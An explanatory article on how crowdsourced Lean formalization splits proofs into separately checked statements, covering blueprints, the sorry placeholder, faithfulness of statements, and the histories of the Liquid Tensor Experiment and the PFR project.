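# What crowdsourced formal mathematics shows about splitting hard reasoning into checkable pieces

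## How a proof is divided into separately checked statements

Formalization means rewriting a mathematical statement and its proof in a language precise enough for a computer program to check every step. These programs, called proof assistants, date from around 1970, and for most of their history one person or a small team did each formalization. Since about 2020, groups of mathematicians, many of whom have never met, have divided the work among themselves, and recently teams of AI agents have done so too. They rewrite a hard proof as a network of small statements, and each worker proves a few of them. The proof assistant checks each proof as it comes in, and the whole theorem is verified once no gaps remain.

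These projects test, more generally, whether people can split a long piece of hard reasoning into parts, give the parts to workers who neither know the whole nor trust one another, and leave the checking to someone or something else. This matters to anyone who wants to supervise AI systems, because such systems increasingly produce work too long or too hard for a person to read through. In formal mathematics the approach works at least sometimes, and we can say exactly why.

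### Lean, its kernel and the word "sorry"

Most of the recent projects use Lean, a proof assistant that the computer scientist Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013. Coq, Isabelle and Mizar can also check the logic of a proof, but Lean has more users than any of them, according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification*. People choose Lean partly for Mathlib, a shared library in which volunteers have formalized much of undergraduate mathematics and a growing amount of research. Mathlib's maintainers review contributions to the library. New projects start from Mathlib, so their contributors don't have to define prime numbers or integrals again.

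Someone who formalizes a theorem in Lean states it and then builds the proof, mostly with tactics. These are short commands, such as "use induction on n" or "simplify", that run fairly complicated programs to find the low-level steps and put them together. The programs may have bugs, and the commands may come from a beginner or from an AI model that tends to make things up. But the result is an explicit record of every inference, which a small separate program, the kernel, checks and then accepts or rejects. Readers therefore have to trust the kernel, but not the tactics or whoever wrote the proof. The manual *Type Checking in Lean 4* describes the kernel as containing only what it needs to build and check expressions in Lean's logic. The kernel can still have bugs, and one discovered in July 2026 would have let it accept a proof of a contradiction. In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug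 #14576*, de Moura (2026) describes a fix within an hour of the report and argues that rechecking proofs with a second, independently written kernel still works as a safeguard if users keep both up to date.

Strangers can accept each other's proofs because the kernel checks them. Lean's placeholder `sorry` also lets them work at the same time. A proof in Lean can cite any earlier theorem by name, and only the theorem's statement is needed. A contributor can therefore write a statement, put `sorry` where the proof should be, and go on to use the result. Lean prints a warning but otherwise treats the statement as proved. `sorry` uses an axiom, `sorryAx`, from which anything follows, and Lean's developers do not intend it for finished work.

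Lean's editor puts a blue double tick beside a theorem as soon as the kernel has accepted its proof, even if the proof cites a lemma that still ends in `sorry`. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in The Lean Language Reference, therefore recommends also running `#print axioms`, which lists every axiom the theorem depends on, directly or through other results. Any remaining `sorry` appears in the list as `sorryAx`. A finished theorem should show at most the three standard axioms of Lean's logic.

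### Infinitely many primes, in three nodes

Euclid's theorem that there are infinitely many primes has a proof short enough to divide completely into separate statements. One standard version, which the Lean community's *Elementary Number Theory* gives as a formalization exercise, starts from n! + 1, where n! is the product 1 · 2 · … · n. Any prime that divides n! + 1 is larger than n. For n = 5, n! + 1 is 121, which is 11 · 11, and 11 is larger than 5.

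The argument falls naturally into two lemmas and a theorem. In Lean they look roughly like this, with the theorem already proved and the lemmas still open:

```
theorem has_prime_factor (m : ℕ) (h : 1 < m) :
    ∃ p, Nat.Prime p ∧ p ∣ m := sorry

theorem not_dvd (n p : ℕ) (hp : Nat.Prime p) (h : p ≤ n) :
    ¬ p ∣ Nat.factorial n + 1 := sorry

theorem prime_above (n : ℕ) :
    ∃ p, Nat.Prime p ∧ n < p := by
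  obtain ⟨p, hp, hd⟩ := has_prime_factor (Nat.factorial n + 1)
    (by have := Nat.factorial_pos n; omega)
  exact ⟨p, hp, not_le.mp fun h => not_dvd n p hp h hd⟩
```

Here ∃ means "there exists", ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not", and the vertical bar means "divides". The first lemma is that every number above 1 has a prime factor, and the second is that no prime up to n divides n! + 1. The theorem is that for every n there is a prime above n. The dependency graph has a node for each of these three statements and an arrow from each lemma to the theorem. No arrow joins the lemmas because neither depends on the other.

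Suppose three strangers, Ana, Bo and Cem, find this file online. Ana proves `prime_above`. Since n! is at least 1, n! + 1 is above 1, so `has_prime_factor` gives her a prime p that divides it. By `not_dvd`, no prime that is at most n divides n! + 1, so p is above n. She can finish this proof without knowing why numbers have prime factors. A week later, Bo proves `not_dvd`. A prime p that is at most n is one of the factors in the product 1 · 2 · … · n, so it divides n!. If it also divided n! + 1, it would divide their difference, 1, which no prime does. Cem proves `has_prime_factor`, the only one of the three that needs induction. If m is prime, it is its own prime factor. Otherwise, some smaller number above 1 divides m, and by induction that number has a prime factor, which also divides m.

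Ana, Bo and Cem could have worked in any order, or all at the same time. Ana's theorem gets its blue ticks as soon as she finishes, but `sorryAx` stays in its list of axioms until Bo and Cem have both finished.

The mathematician Terence Tao, who has led several of these projects, calls this "decoupling". People can prove a lemma without fully understanding the proof it belongs to, as in the example of Ana, Bo and Cem. People who do understand the proof can plan it without knowing how Lean works, but they need somewhere to write the plan.

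### The blueprint, by hand and from the code

A proof with three nodes is easy to keep track of, but a research-level proof may need hundreds, and then contributors want to see which statements exist, which depend on which, and which are free to work on. They usually use a blueprint, a readable account of the proof that its author has split into nodes and linked to the formal code. Patrick Massot built leanblueprint, the standard tool for making blueprints, in 2020 for a project on Stephen Smale's 1958 theorem about turning a sphere inside out.

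A blueprint's author writes ordinary LaTeX, the typesetting language of mathematics, and adds a few marks that PyPI's *Lean blueprints*, the tool's documentation, explains with an example. The entry for Ana's theorem would be something like this:

```
\begin{theorem}
  \label{thm:prime_above}
  \lean{prime_above}
  \leanok
  For every $n$ there is a prime $p > n$.
\end{theorem}
\begin{proof}
  \leanok
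  \uses{lem:has_prime_factor, lem:not_dvd}
  Take a prime factor of $n! + 1$.
\end{proof}
```

The mark `\lean` names the matching theorem in the code. `\uses` lists the nodes this one relies on, and every arrow in the graph comes from such a list. An author can put `\uses` under the statement, for definitions needed to make sense of the claim, or under the proof, for lemmas used only in the argument. `\leanok` appears twice, once to mark that the formal statement is in place and once to mark that the formal proof is.

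The tool colours the nodes according to these marks. Blue means that a statement or proof is ready to formalize, green that somebody has formalized it, and orange that the plan still needs work. Before Ana arrives, all three nodes in the primes example are blue inside. When she finishes, hers turns green, above two blue ones. It turns a darker green only after Bo and Cem have finished, when nothing underneath it is missing. Contributors to large projects see plain green above blue fairly often, because someone has formalized the consequences of a big theorem before the theorem itself, or because a prerequisite has turned out harder than it looked.

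This graph does not certify the proof. When Han (2023), in *CFP*, asked Lean users how the tool might improve, several were surprised to learn how much of the graph is typed by hand. The author enters both the arrows and the `\leanok` marks, and nothing prevents `\leanok` from being put on a proof that ends in `sorry`. At that time the software did not check whether the arrows formed a cycle, though Massot thought the check would be easy to add. The command `checkdecls` does confirm that each name after `\lean` exists in the project or in Mathlib, but the reader has to judge whether the LaTeX sentence and the Lean statement mean the same thing. Massot (2024), in *blueprint changes*, later moved the graph-drawing code into a separate plug-in that he wrote "has nothing to do with Lean".

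Massot wanted mathematicians to be able to write a blueprint without learning Lean, and to turn an existing paper into one gradually. He also thought that software that guessed the arrows from a paper's cross-references would miss many of them. Tao gave a different kind of reason in the same discussion. He had deleted some correct arrows, those leading back to basic definitions such as entropy, because they cluttered the graph. A graph with correct arrows missing can still guide people well, but it is a poor basis for a guarantee.

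*LeanArchitect* (Zhu, Monticone and colleagues, 2026) takes the blueprint's arrows from the code. Contributors tag a theorem in the Lean file as a blueprint node. The tool then traces every name in the theorem's statement and proof until it reaches other tagged nodes, and adds an arrow for each one. It sets the `\leanok` marks by looking for `sorry`, the placeholder for a missing proof, and passes the result to leanblueprint, which still draws the graph. An unproved node has no proof to trace, so the planner can use a variant of the placeholder, `sorry_using`, to list the lemmas the proof is expected to need. The arrows from that list are predictions until the proof is written and the tool can read its dependencies from the code.

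When the team ran five existing projects through a conversion script, the predicted dependencies did not always match the actual ones. In the project on Carleson's theorem, a result about Fourier series, one node was unused because the proofs relied on a closely related statement instead. In a project on Brownian motion, a missing arrow had made a lemma look unused when other results needed it. These errors were in the dependency graphs and did not affect the mathematics. A more interesting error appeared in a project on the prime number theorem, where Tao saw from the automatically generated graph that an AI-generated proof of one lemma used none of the lemmas around it. The proof was valid, but the lemma's formal statement was wrong, and so much easier to prove than the intended one that the preparatory work was unnecessary.

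### Why the pieces add up

If the map is accurate, it follows that the theorem at the top is true, even if nobody has read the whole proof. A node's children are the nodes it directly relies on, and a leaf is a node without children. The argument for this conclusion has three premises.

1. For every node, a checker has accepted a proof of its statement from the statements of its children.
2. The graph has no cycles.
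3. Every leaf has a proof from the axioms and the library alone.

The top theorem holds because each statement's proof from its children is sound, every leaf has a proof, and the graph is finite and has no cycles. If the theorem were false, at least one of its children would be false, then at least one of that child's children, and so on down the graph. This chain would have to end at a false leaf, which is impossible because every leaf has been proved.

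No premise concerns who wrote the proofs, in what order, or whether anyone understands more than one of them, which makes the method attractive for work among strangers. The argument does require each statement to be the same at both ends of an arrow, so that Bo proves exactly what Ana assumed. Lean ensures this automatically, because each theorem has one name and one statement, and everybody cites it by name.

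The ban on cycles is necessary because false statements in a cycle can all have valid proofs from one another. Suppose a graph has two nodes, 0 = 1 and 1 = 2, each the child of the other. Adding 1 to both sides of 0 = 1 proves 1 = 2, and subtracting 1 from both sides of 1 = 2 proves 0 = 1, so each node has a checked proof from its child. The graph has no leaves, so it is vacuously true that every leaf has a proof. Yet both statements are false, and the descent in search of a false leaf never ends.

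Circular reasoning cannot occur within one finished Lean file, since a theorem may cite only what Lean has already accepted, but it can occur when volunteers work on separate copies. Suppose one volunteer's copy has a `sorry` in place of a proof of 1 = 2, and another's has a `sorry` in place of a proof of 0 = 1. The first can use 1 = 2 to prove 0 = 1, and the second can use 0 = 1 to prove 1 = 2. The kernel accepts both proofs, and neither volunteer's own proof contains a `sorry`. The circularity shows only when somebody tries to merge the two files and finds no order in which to put the theorems. In 2023, while sketching a website where casual visitors could work on single nodes, Tao foresaw that a visitor could "prove" a node by importing a later result that already relied on it. He thought that a human reviewer or an automatic filter might have to catch such submissions.

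A node that ends in `sorry` cites nothing, so in the code it is an unproved leaf. Usually the proof is just unfinished, but the statement may also be false. Suppose the word "prime" had been left out of `not_dvd` in the primes example, so that the lemma said no number up to n divides n! + 1. This is false for every n from 1 upwards, because 1 divides every number. Ana would not have noticed, since her proof works just as well from the false lemma. Her node would turn green, and Bo would be unable to prove his, however long he tried.

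Zhu and colleagues ran into much the same problem when they had GPT-5 Pro, a language model, draft a blueprint for a version of Taylor's theorem in several variables, and had Aristotle, an AI prover, try to fill in the nodes. After a round of revisions, Aristotle had proved all but three. In those three, the draft used Lean's ordinary derivative where it should have used the derivative relative to an interval, and some of the lemmas were false as stated. The researchers corrected the statements by hand and then proved the remaining nodes themselves. They count it as an advantage of the blueprint that the failures were local. That seems right, because people could see from the three unproved nodes where to look, which they could not have seen from a failed attempt at the whole proof.

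### Right statements, and where nodes come from

The composition argument does not cover two matters. One is whether the top statement means what people think it means, which is called faithfulness. The kernel checks a proof against a statement and has no access to anyone's intentions. If someone replaces the "and" sign in `prime_above` with an "implies" arrow, the theorem claims that there is a number p such that *if* p is prime, then p is above n. A contributor can then prove it in one line by choosing p = 4, because 4 is not prime and the condition never applies. The kernel correctly accepts this proof, but the theorem establishes nothing about primes.

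Two formal statements of a theorem can differ without either being mistaken. Mathlib's version of Euclid's theorem, in LeanSearch's *Mathlib.Data.Nat.Prime.Infinite*, gives a prime that is at least n, while `prime_above` gives one strictly above n. Both are fair renderings, and applying the first to n + 1 gives the second, but a person has to judge whether a rendering is fair. There is less to judge than the size of these projects might suggest, because a reader who trusts the kernel needs to examine only the top statement and the definitions in it. A badly chosen lemma in the middle either resists proof, as Bo's did, or still serves its purpose. Because only the top statement and its definitions need examining, Lean's developers have built a tool called comparator. Someone writes the top statement in a separate, trusted file, and the tool checks that a submitted proof establishes exactly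 that statement. The developers recommend it for high-stakes cases in which a submitter might be trying to cheat, and they class unreviewed AI-generated proofs with deliberately misleading ones.

The idea in Euclid's proof is to look at n! + 1, and that number was already in the statement of `not_dvd` when Bo, Ana and Cem opened the file. Whoever wrote the statement had done the hard part. The theorem can also be proved without this division into nodes. Mathlib proves it as a single node of about ten lines, which contains Bo's argument and uses an existing function for the smallest factor in place of Cem's lemma.

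It is just as easy to divide a proof badly. For example, Euclid's theorem follows in one line from a single lemma, that for every n there is a prime above n whose last digit is 7. The graph has no cycles and the lemma is true, but the lemma is a case of Dirichlet's theorem on primes in arithmetic progressions, which is far harder to prove than Euclid's theorem. The three premises rule out a false conclusion, but neither they nor any checker rules out a division that leaves all the difficulty in one leaf or adds to it.

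For years the planners were mathematicians who already had a proof on paper. AI systems now do some of the planning. *Goedel-Architect*, by Chung, Cai and colleagues, describes a system that generates the whole blueprint, including formal statements and dependencies, before its prover starts on the lemmas. A proof in ordinary language is an optional aid. In the Taylor experiment, the planning was weaker than the proving. Asking GPT-5 Pro to "refine" its blueprint did not reliably address the cause of a failure. Zhu and colleagues attribute this partly to the prover's limited feedback, which listed the unsolved nodes but included no counterexamples or hints of missing lemmas. A planner cannot tell from such a list whether a node is false, true but too hard to prove, or true but in need of one more lemma, and each case requires a different repair.

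## The Liquid Tensor Experiment: checking a proof its author doubted

In July 2019 Peter Scholze, a mathematician at the University of Bonn, spent a week proving a theorem almost entirely in his head. According to Quanta Magazine's *Proof Assistant Makes Jump to Big-League Math* (2021), he had all but one piece by Thursday afternoon and finished on Friday because he doubted he could rebuild the argument in his memory after a weekend away. He wrote the proof down in November. A year later he still wasn't certain it was right, and he asked Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London and a prominent advocate of Lean, whether a computer could check it.

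Buzzard passed the question to other Lean users, including Johan Commelin, a postdoctoral researcher in Freiburg who already knew some of the surrounding theory. Commelin thought the job could take a year or more. He worried that other mathematicians would take little interest in the result because they considered the theorem already proved, so he asked Scholze to explain in public why a check mattered. Scholze did so on Buzzard's blog on 5 December 2020, in a post titled "Liquid Tensor Experiment" after the rock band Liquid Tension Experiment.

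In *Liquid tensor experiment*, Scholze listed ten reasons for wanting the proof formally checked. He thought this might be his most important theorem so far, and being 99.9% sure of it was not enough. He and Dustin Clausen, who had proved it with him, expected other people to use it as a black box, so a mistake might never be found. Study groups around the world were reading their theory, but all the ones he knew of had stopped short of this proof. He also worried that he could convince people of a wrong proof. He had twice received full marks for a wrong solution in the selection exams for the mathematical olympiad, and some top mathematicians had been satisfied with his proof of a well-known conjecture before a fatal mistake turned up in it.

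### The theorem and the part that might fail

Scholze and Clausen want to replace topological spaces, the usual setting for continuity, with objects called condensed sets. A condensed set records how profinite sets map into a space. A profinite set is a limit of finite sets, and no two of its points are connected. For example, the infinite decimal expansions of numbers from 0 to 1 form a profinite set when treated as sequences of digits. We get the continuous interval from 0 to 1 only after gluing together expansions of the same number, such as 0.0999… and 0.1000….

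Algebra works much better with condensed objects than with topological ones, but until this theorem it was unclear whether condensed objects could also be used for functional analysis, the study of infinite-dimensional spaces, over the real numbers. For a space M of measures on some dust and a space V whose elements have lengths, the theorem states that certain groups Extⁱ(M, V) are zero for every i from 1 upwards. Ext¹ counts the ways to build a larger object that contains V and leaves M when we divide V out. For example, from two copies of the integers modulo 2, we can build the integers modulo 4 or put the copies side by side, so Ext¹ has two elements. If Ext¹ is zero, putting them side by side is the only way. The higher groups do the same for longer constructions. The theorem therefore means, roughly, that cutting real spaces into dust creates no unexpected ways to put them back together.

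The proof combines algebra with estimates, which fit together badly. Adding two real numbers within a bound can give a number outside it, as 1 + 1 does when the bound is 1, so anyone doing the algebra has to record at each step how much the sizes may have grown. The central statement, Theorem 9.5 in Scholze's lecture notes, repeats the form "for every … there is …" three times, and its proof works only if the constants are chosen in the right order. Scholze thought it might be the most logically involved statement he had ever proved.

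### From lecture notes to Lean

Scholze told Commelin that he was unsure about Theorem 9.4, which follows from Theorem 9.5. In *Liquid Tensor Experiment*, Commelin (2023) describes making Theorem 9.4 the first target and spending a month writing its statement in Lean before opening the project to others. The theorem concerns chains of groups linked by maps. For every number m, there must be constants that control the first m steps of the chain, and the same constants must work for every finite set S and every V. The statement doesn't involve condensed sets or Ext, so the team could test the doubtful part of the proof before anyone had formalized the theory around it.

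Commelin worked through the lecture notes a lemma at a time. For the longer arguments he first wrote a skeleton, a set of formal statements with `sorry` in place of proofs. Then he listed the open ones on Zulip, the Lean users' chat platform, and volunteers claimed those that suited them. These plans were provisional. When Commelin (2021) announced the skeleton for Theorem 9.5 in *thm95.double_complex*, a central definition still lacked some hypotheses and many constants had no values, and he expected to work both out along the way. The next day he suggested three files as targets for the weekend. Buzzard said he would start on one in ten minutes, and he finished it less than two and a half hours later.

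The project also had a blueprint, made with a tool Patrick Massot had written the year before, but the team disagreed about when to write it. Commelin (2021) opened a chat in *truncation* with a question about the proof. In that chat, on 12 March 2021, Scholze said he had expected someone to expand his notes into a detailed paper version first. The blueprint looked to him more like documentation of finished Lean code. Massot replied that he kept arguing for a detailed blueprint before formalization but could not persuade anyone else.

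Commelin preferred to write Lean directly because it caught his many small mistakes, which he would have missed in a blueprint. The team had also split one of the constants in two, and he found it hard to predict which proofs this would change. He also enjoyed removing `sorry`s, but not writing blueprints. Mario Carneiro, a Lean expert then finishing a PhD, thought the blueprint was the place to catch big errors, because they are easier to fix there. He also pointed out that people who know only the mathematics, or only Lean, need a blueprint to contribute. But very few people could write one, and most of them were busy formalizing.

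Commelin's way prevailed, at least for the first half. Some blueprint nodes existed before their proofs, but Scholze noticed that these were mostly passages copied from his notes. Two months after the team had finished Theorem 9.4, the Lean community's *Blueprint for the Liquid Tensor Experiment* (2021) still had a final section taken almost word for word from the notes. The completed version instead has two parts, each with its own dependency graph. The first is a self-contained proof of the first target, and the second derives the main theorem.

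By the March discussion, the project had about 12,000 lines of code, and Scholze guessed the code was around ten times as long as the text it covered. Commelin finished formalizing Theorem 9.4 on the night of 28 to 29 May 2021, a little under six months after the challenge.

### The one-mind barrier

Scholze had found it nearly impossible to keep all the objects of the proof in his "RAM", and he suspected that readers had the same problem. Commelin said his own attempts to understand the proof on paper had "all failed dramatically". Somebody normally has to hold a proof in mind to check it, so a proof too big for one mind is hard to check. The title of a talk Commelin gave about the project, *Breaking the one-mind-barrier*, refers to this limit.

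Commelin and Topaz (2023), in *Abstraction boundaries and spec driven development in pure mathematics*, explain how the project got past the limit. Adam Topaz, a mathematician at the University of Alberta, led the project with Commelin. An abstraction boundary separates what an object does from how it is built, and the object's specification lists the properties that other people may rely on. Mathematicians often use such boundaries, as when they apply a famous theorem without having read its proof, but on paper an author can still write "by the proof of Lemma 3" and rely on details behind the boundary. In Lean, other proofs can't use the details of a finished proof, and a proof that is still a `sorry` has no details to use.

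One of their examples is the fact that condensed abelian groups form an abelian category, which means that the standard tools of algebra apply to them. In Lean the project could begin with a single line:

```
instance : abelian (Condensed Ab) := sorry
```

After that, everyone could use those tools on condensed abelian groups. Someone who also needed to add two maps between such groups could write down how in a second statement, again with `sorry`. Later, a contributor could split the first `sorry` into six smaller ones and let others prove them. Commelin and Topaz call each `sorry` a debt that the project must eventually repay. The team once had to redefine Ext to apply to chains of groups as well as single groups. Proofs that used only the specification should still work after such a change, and Lean flags any that don't.

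They conclude that a contributor no longer needs to remember, "or even understand", the project as a whole. Some contributors' experiences support this. In *freestyle*, a thread that Commelin (2021) opened as an April Fools' joke, Riccardo Brasca recalled being surprised to prove the normed snake lemma, a result from late in the paper, within days of first looking at the project. He credited Commelin, who had already set up the foundations in the right way. Bhavik Mehta, a graduate student in Cambridge, spent a week in May 2021 on Gordan's lemma, a statement close to his own work in combinatorial geometry.

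But in March 2021 two specifications turned out to be wrong, and noticing the errors required knowing what the specifications were for. The first concerned the equalizer of two maps out of V, which is the part of V on which they agree. The team had taken it from Lean's general theory of categories, which describes an equalizer only by how other maps pass through it. A copy with all its lengths doubled also fits that description, so nobody could prove that lengths in the equalizer match lengths in V. This wouldn't matter for most purposes, but here the constants in Theorem 9.4 were supposed to be the same as those in 9.5.

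Two days earlier, in *possible targets for this week*, Commelin (2021) had offered the step from 9.5 to 9.4 as a job that shouldn't be hard, and Brasca was making good progress on a lemma for it. Brasca's lemma was fine, but the step could not be proved from it. In *9.5 => 9.4 pain*, Commelin (2021) explained that the project could either rebuild a lot of code or accept odd constants. Buzzard suggested allowing only maps that never increase lengths, but the project needed some that do. About four hours after reporting the problem, Commelin solved it by defining the equalizer explicitly as a subset of V whose elements keep their lengths from V.

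The second case arose in the proof of Lemma 9.6, which works by induction on the length of a chain. Each step shortens the chain by cutting off its beginning. Commelin had written a sublemma stating that control of the shorter chain gives control of the whole, and it struck him as "fishy". He was right, since the shorter chain carries too little information about the part cut off. Scholze asked whether control of that part wasn't already a hypothesis. It was, both in his notes and in Commelin's formal statement of Lemma 9.6, but the argument now ran through four Lean files and the sublemma was missing the hypothesis. They found the omission within a quarter of an hour. A volunteer working on the sublemma alone would have been unable to prove it, even though its specification was clear.

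Commelin knew about this danger, and on 20 March he marked the "deceptive" `sorry`s that nobody could prove yet, so that volunteers would leave them alone. He could do this only because he knew roughly how the whole argument went. Contributors still needed context in the second half of the project. In January 2022 Filippo Nuccio, who was close to finishing a theorem about spaces of measures, asked where the project would use it because he wanted his final statement to match (Nuccio, 2022, *SES of thm 6.9*). Nobody had used it yet, and Commelin told him that the application could be adapted to whatever he proved.

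In March 2021 Carneiro thought that, without a detailed blueprint, contributors to this proof had to be both very good mathematicians and very good Lean users. He noted that few undergraduates had joined, although many contribute to Mathlib. So abstraction boundaries did let people prove single statements without knowing the whole proof, but most of those people were already experts, and somebody who knew what lay on both sides had to draw the boundaries. Commelin became that person. In June 2021 Scholze named the computer and Johan Commelin as those who now understood the proof besides its authors. A month later Commelin (2021) posted ten pages covering the entire argument, two of them on Theorem 9.4, in *summary of proof*. He said his understanding grew gradually as he worked in Lean, so the project overcame the one-mind barrier partly by bringing another person to understand the whole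 proof.

### Errors in the notes, and questions for Scholze

The missing hypothesis and the equalizer were problems with the formalization. The lecture notes also had errors, though none was fatal. In a June 2021 blog post, which Commelin quotes, Scholze called the written proof correct up to "some usual slight imprecisions". Two of them had worried him. One was a subtlety about quotient norms, the lengths that elements receive when we divide one space by another. He said he sweated a little on the day it came up, but minor changes to the argument were enough. The other was in Lemma 9.6 again, where he had misstated the third hypothesis. He had asked for the check with this kind of oversight in mind. The proof "walks a fine line", he wrote, and if some step had needed constants quite different from the ones he claimed, the whole proof might have failed.

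The chat archive gives an idea of how often Scholze had to explain a step himself, with three explanations of the mathematics in eight days. On 8 March 2021 he told Commelin which half of one proposition the proof needed, and that it needed only one direction of a standard theorem, the Dold–Kan correspondence. Shortly afterwards he noticed that an even simpler construction would do. On 12 March he helped find the missing hypothesis. On 15 March Commelin was confused by a passage about adjusting the chains, and Scholze explained that skipping the adjustment would change the constants, but in a controllable way (Commelin 2021, *The system of Mbar r' S is not (yet) admissible*). Commelin also mentioned that he sometimes got stuck on inequalities and that Scholze was quick to help.

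He told Quanta Magazine that Scholze "was always within reach", and the announcement at the end of the project credits Scholze with continuous mathematical support. Contributors may not have needed to hold the whole proof in their heads, but they could ask the person who had invented it and usually got an answer the same day. This makes the project weaker evidence about what strangers can do with only a written plan.

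### The second year

Verifying Theorem 9.4 removed Scholze's remaining doubts about the proof, but the challenge was to check the main theorem, which took another year. In his original post he had predicted that the argument would need mostly undergraduate mathematics, plus some general topos theory, homological algebra and, at one point, stable homotopy theory. Much of the second year went into those more advanced subjects.

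The team could not even state the main theorem properly without a definition of Ext. According to the Lean community's *Liquid Tensor Experiment* update, Scott Morrison had added definitions of Ext to Mathlib. Topaz had proved the result that makes condensed abelian groups an abelian category, and he and Brasca had formalized the snake lemma, a basic tool for calculating with chains of groups. Andrew Yang was building further machinery for such chains, while Nuccio worked on the spaces of measures. Little of this was in doubt, and mathematicians would take most of it for granted on paper, but all of it had to exist in Lean before anyone could connect Theorem 9.4 to the theorem Scholze had asked about.

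The stable homotopy theory was a harder problem. To calculate Ext groups, mathematicians usually replace an object A with a chain of simpler ones, called a resolution. Scholze's notes use Breen–Deligne resolutions, which provide such a chain for every abelian group by one uniform recipe. The proof that they exist relies on homotopy theory that nobody had formalized. In the spirit of a specification, Commelin wrote down the properties that the argument needed from these resolutions, and found that an easier object would do. There were two main properties:

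1. The recipe is functorial, so that a map between two groups also gives a map between their chains.
2. Applied to the sum of two groups, the recipe gives the sum of their two chains, up to a harmless kind of deformation called homotopy.

MacLane's Q′ construction has both, and the team could formalize it directly. It does not give a resolution of A, so they needed a lemma that if Extⁱ(Q′(A), B) is zero for every i ≥ 0, then so is Extⁱ(A, B). As far as they knew, this lemma was not in the literature. The simplification is the best argument in the project for writing specifications first. Scholze could cite Breen–Deligne resolutions as a known result on paper, so he had no reason to ask how much of them he was using. The team had a reason to ask because someone would have had to build them in Lean.

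In May 2022, the two halves of the proof were still not connected. Commelin (2022) asked for help in the thread *bicomplex glue* with a statement about a grid of groups that would connect them, because he could not find an easy proof. On 11 July, Topaz (2022) reported in *Q' SES* that one file lacked the assumption that certain constants eventually exceed any given bound. He warned that adding it might break things elsewhere. The proof was complete on 14 July.

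The draft announcement, *blogpost* (Commelin, 2022), names Commelin as leader and credits Topaz with "vast amounts" of the algebra. It also lists sixteen other people who took part in the formalization and six more who gave technical help. One of those six, Ben Toner, counted 90,967 lines of code, with 3,400 lemmas, 2,360 definitions and 136 theorems. Writing the project up for human readers was harder to organize. In April 2024, Commelin apologized in *Writing the LTE paper* (Commelin, 2024) that there was still no paper after several false starts.

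### What convinced Scholze, and what he learned

The main theorem fits on two lines of Lean, but its statement depends on more than a thousand definitions, too many for a reader to go through. If somebody had defined Ext so that it was always zero, the theorem would be trivially true and the kernel would accept it. Commelin and Topaz therefore added a folder of short examples that show the objects in the theorem behaving as mathematicians expect. One of them proves that Ext¹ of the integers modulo n with themselves is again the integers modulo n. For n = 2 this gives the two elements described earlier, so an Ext that was always zero would fail the test.

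Scholze agreed that nobody could feasibly check all the definitions. After the project ended, he wrote that the first half had "radically changed" his confidence, when he could watch the team follow his manuscript line by line and catch small slips. The second half added nothing, although he joked that he was already at 100% by then. The kernel's check of the full theorem mattered less to him than having seen careful people translate the part he was afraid of, using a program that required every step.

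Scholze also learned why his proof works. Instead of staying in the real numbers, the proof moves to a ring of series in a variable T with integer coefficients. Setting T to 1/10 turns these series into something like decimal expansions. At the time of the challenge, Scholze did not understand why this detour was necessary, and he had asked whether anyone could avoid it. The team had to formalize a good deal of convex geometry to prove Gordan's lemma, and this made him realize that the detour turns a non-convex problem over the real numbers into a convex problem over the integers.

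## The Polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture: a new proof formalized within weeks

The Liquid Tensor Experiment took nineteen months, and its team wrote much of the plan during the project. In November 2023, Terence Tao and three colleagues released a proof of the Polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture, and four days later Tao opened a project to formalize it. He wrote most of the plan before the volunteers wrote most of the code, and they finished in about three weeks.

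### Sets with few sums

The theorem is about strings of n bits, added place by place without carrying, so that 1 + 1 = 0. For example, with n = 9, let A contain the eight strings that begin with six zeros, together with 100000000. Adding every pair from A, including each string to itself, gives only 16 different strings. The nine strings with a single 1, added the same way, give 37. A has few sums because it is almost a subspace, a set that contains the sum of any two of its members. The first eight strings form a subspace, and the ninth belongs to a shifted copy of it.

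According to the Polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture, or PFR, a set with few sums always looks something like this example. If a set A has at most K times as many sums as elements, then A can be covered by a limited number of shifted copies of a subspace H that is no larger than A. In the example, K is 16/9 and two copies are enough. In earlier theorems, the limit on the number of copies grew faster than any power of K, and the conjecture was that a fixed power would be enough. The new proof achieved a limit of 2K¹², according to the project's home page, *The Polynomial Freiman-Ruzsa Conjecture*.

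Katalin Marton first proposed the conjecture, despite its name. Timothy Gowers, Ben Green, Freddie Manners and Tao shared their proof on 9 November 2023. Nets Katz, a mathematician not involved in the work, calls it "beautifully straightforward" in Quanta Magazine's *A Team of Math Proves a Critical Link Between Addition and Sets* (2023).

The proof replaces sets with random variables, and sizes with entropy, which measures how unpredictable a variable is. It uses entropy to define the Ruzsa distance between two variables, which is zero exactly when both are spread evenly over shifted copies of the same subspace. The proof then gives every pair of variables a score, τ, which adds the distance between the two to a small multiple of how far each is from its starting variable. Some pair has the lowest score. If the distance between its members were not zero, the paper's estimates would produce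 a pair with a lower score, which is impossible. So the distance is zero, and the pair supplies the subspace H.

### The plan comes first

Scholze had wanted a check of a proof he doubted. When Tao announced his project on 13 November in *Welcome!* (Tao, 2023), he said he was already quite confident of the paper. He wanted to learn how people formalize a proof together. Yaël Dillies, who had recently set up a similar project, put the skeleton of a blueprint online within two days. Tao then worked through the paper, writing nodes in LaTeX and matching stubs in Lean, starting with the basic facts about entropy in the appendix. By 20 November, as he reported in *Update thread!* (Tao, 2023), the blueprint described all the main steps more or less completely, and each step had a statement in Lean.

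In *Blueprint is starting!* (2023), Tao said he had aimed for roughly one blueprint node per Lean lemma, including trivial corollaries. Dillies thought a blueprint was more useful with fewer items. The small nodes also made progress harder to judge from the graph. When Johan Commelin guessed from the colours that the project was half done, Dillies warned that the early part looked bigger than it was because every entropy lemma had its own node. Tao replied that many of the later theorems needed only half a dozen of those lemmas and some algebra.

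The blueprint's files record every change, and the blog post *How to (actually) prove it* uses them to animate its growth. New nodes often appear in bursts, presumably when a mathematician has just sketched another part of the proof, and then turn blue and green one by one. The earlier project on turning a sphere inside out had fewer bursts. Its contributors seem to have finished clusters of results first and connected them later.

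### Claiming a task

On 21 November Jonas Bayer, a newcomer to the project, asked which lemma would be good to start with. Tao replied with a list of eleven, six of which he expected to have short proofs. He sketched the argument for most of them in a sentence or two. People claimed a lemma by replying in the chat, and Tao edited the list to show who had taken what. He started a new list every few days. The second, in Tao's *New version of "outstanding tasks"* (2023), grew to 22 tasks. Kevin Buzzard remarked there that the Liquid Tensor Experiment had used no such lists, and that people had mostly decided among themselves what to do next.

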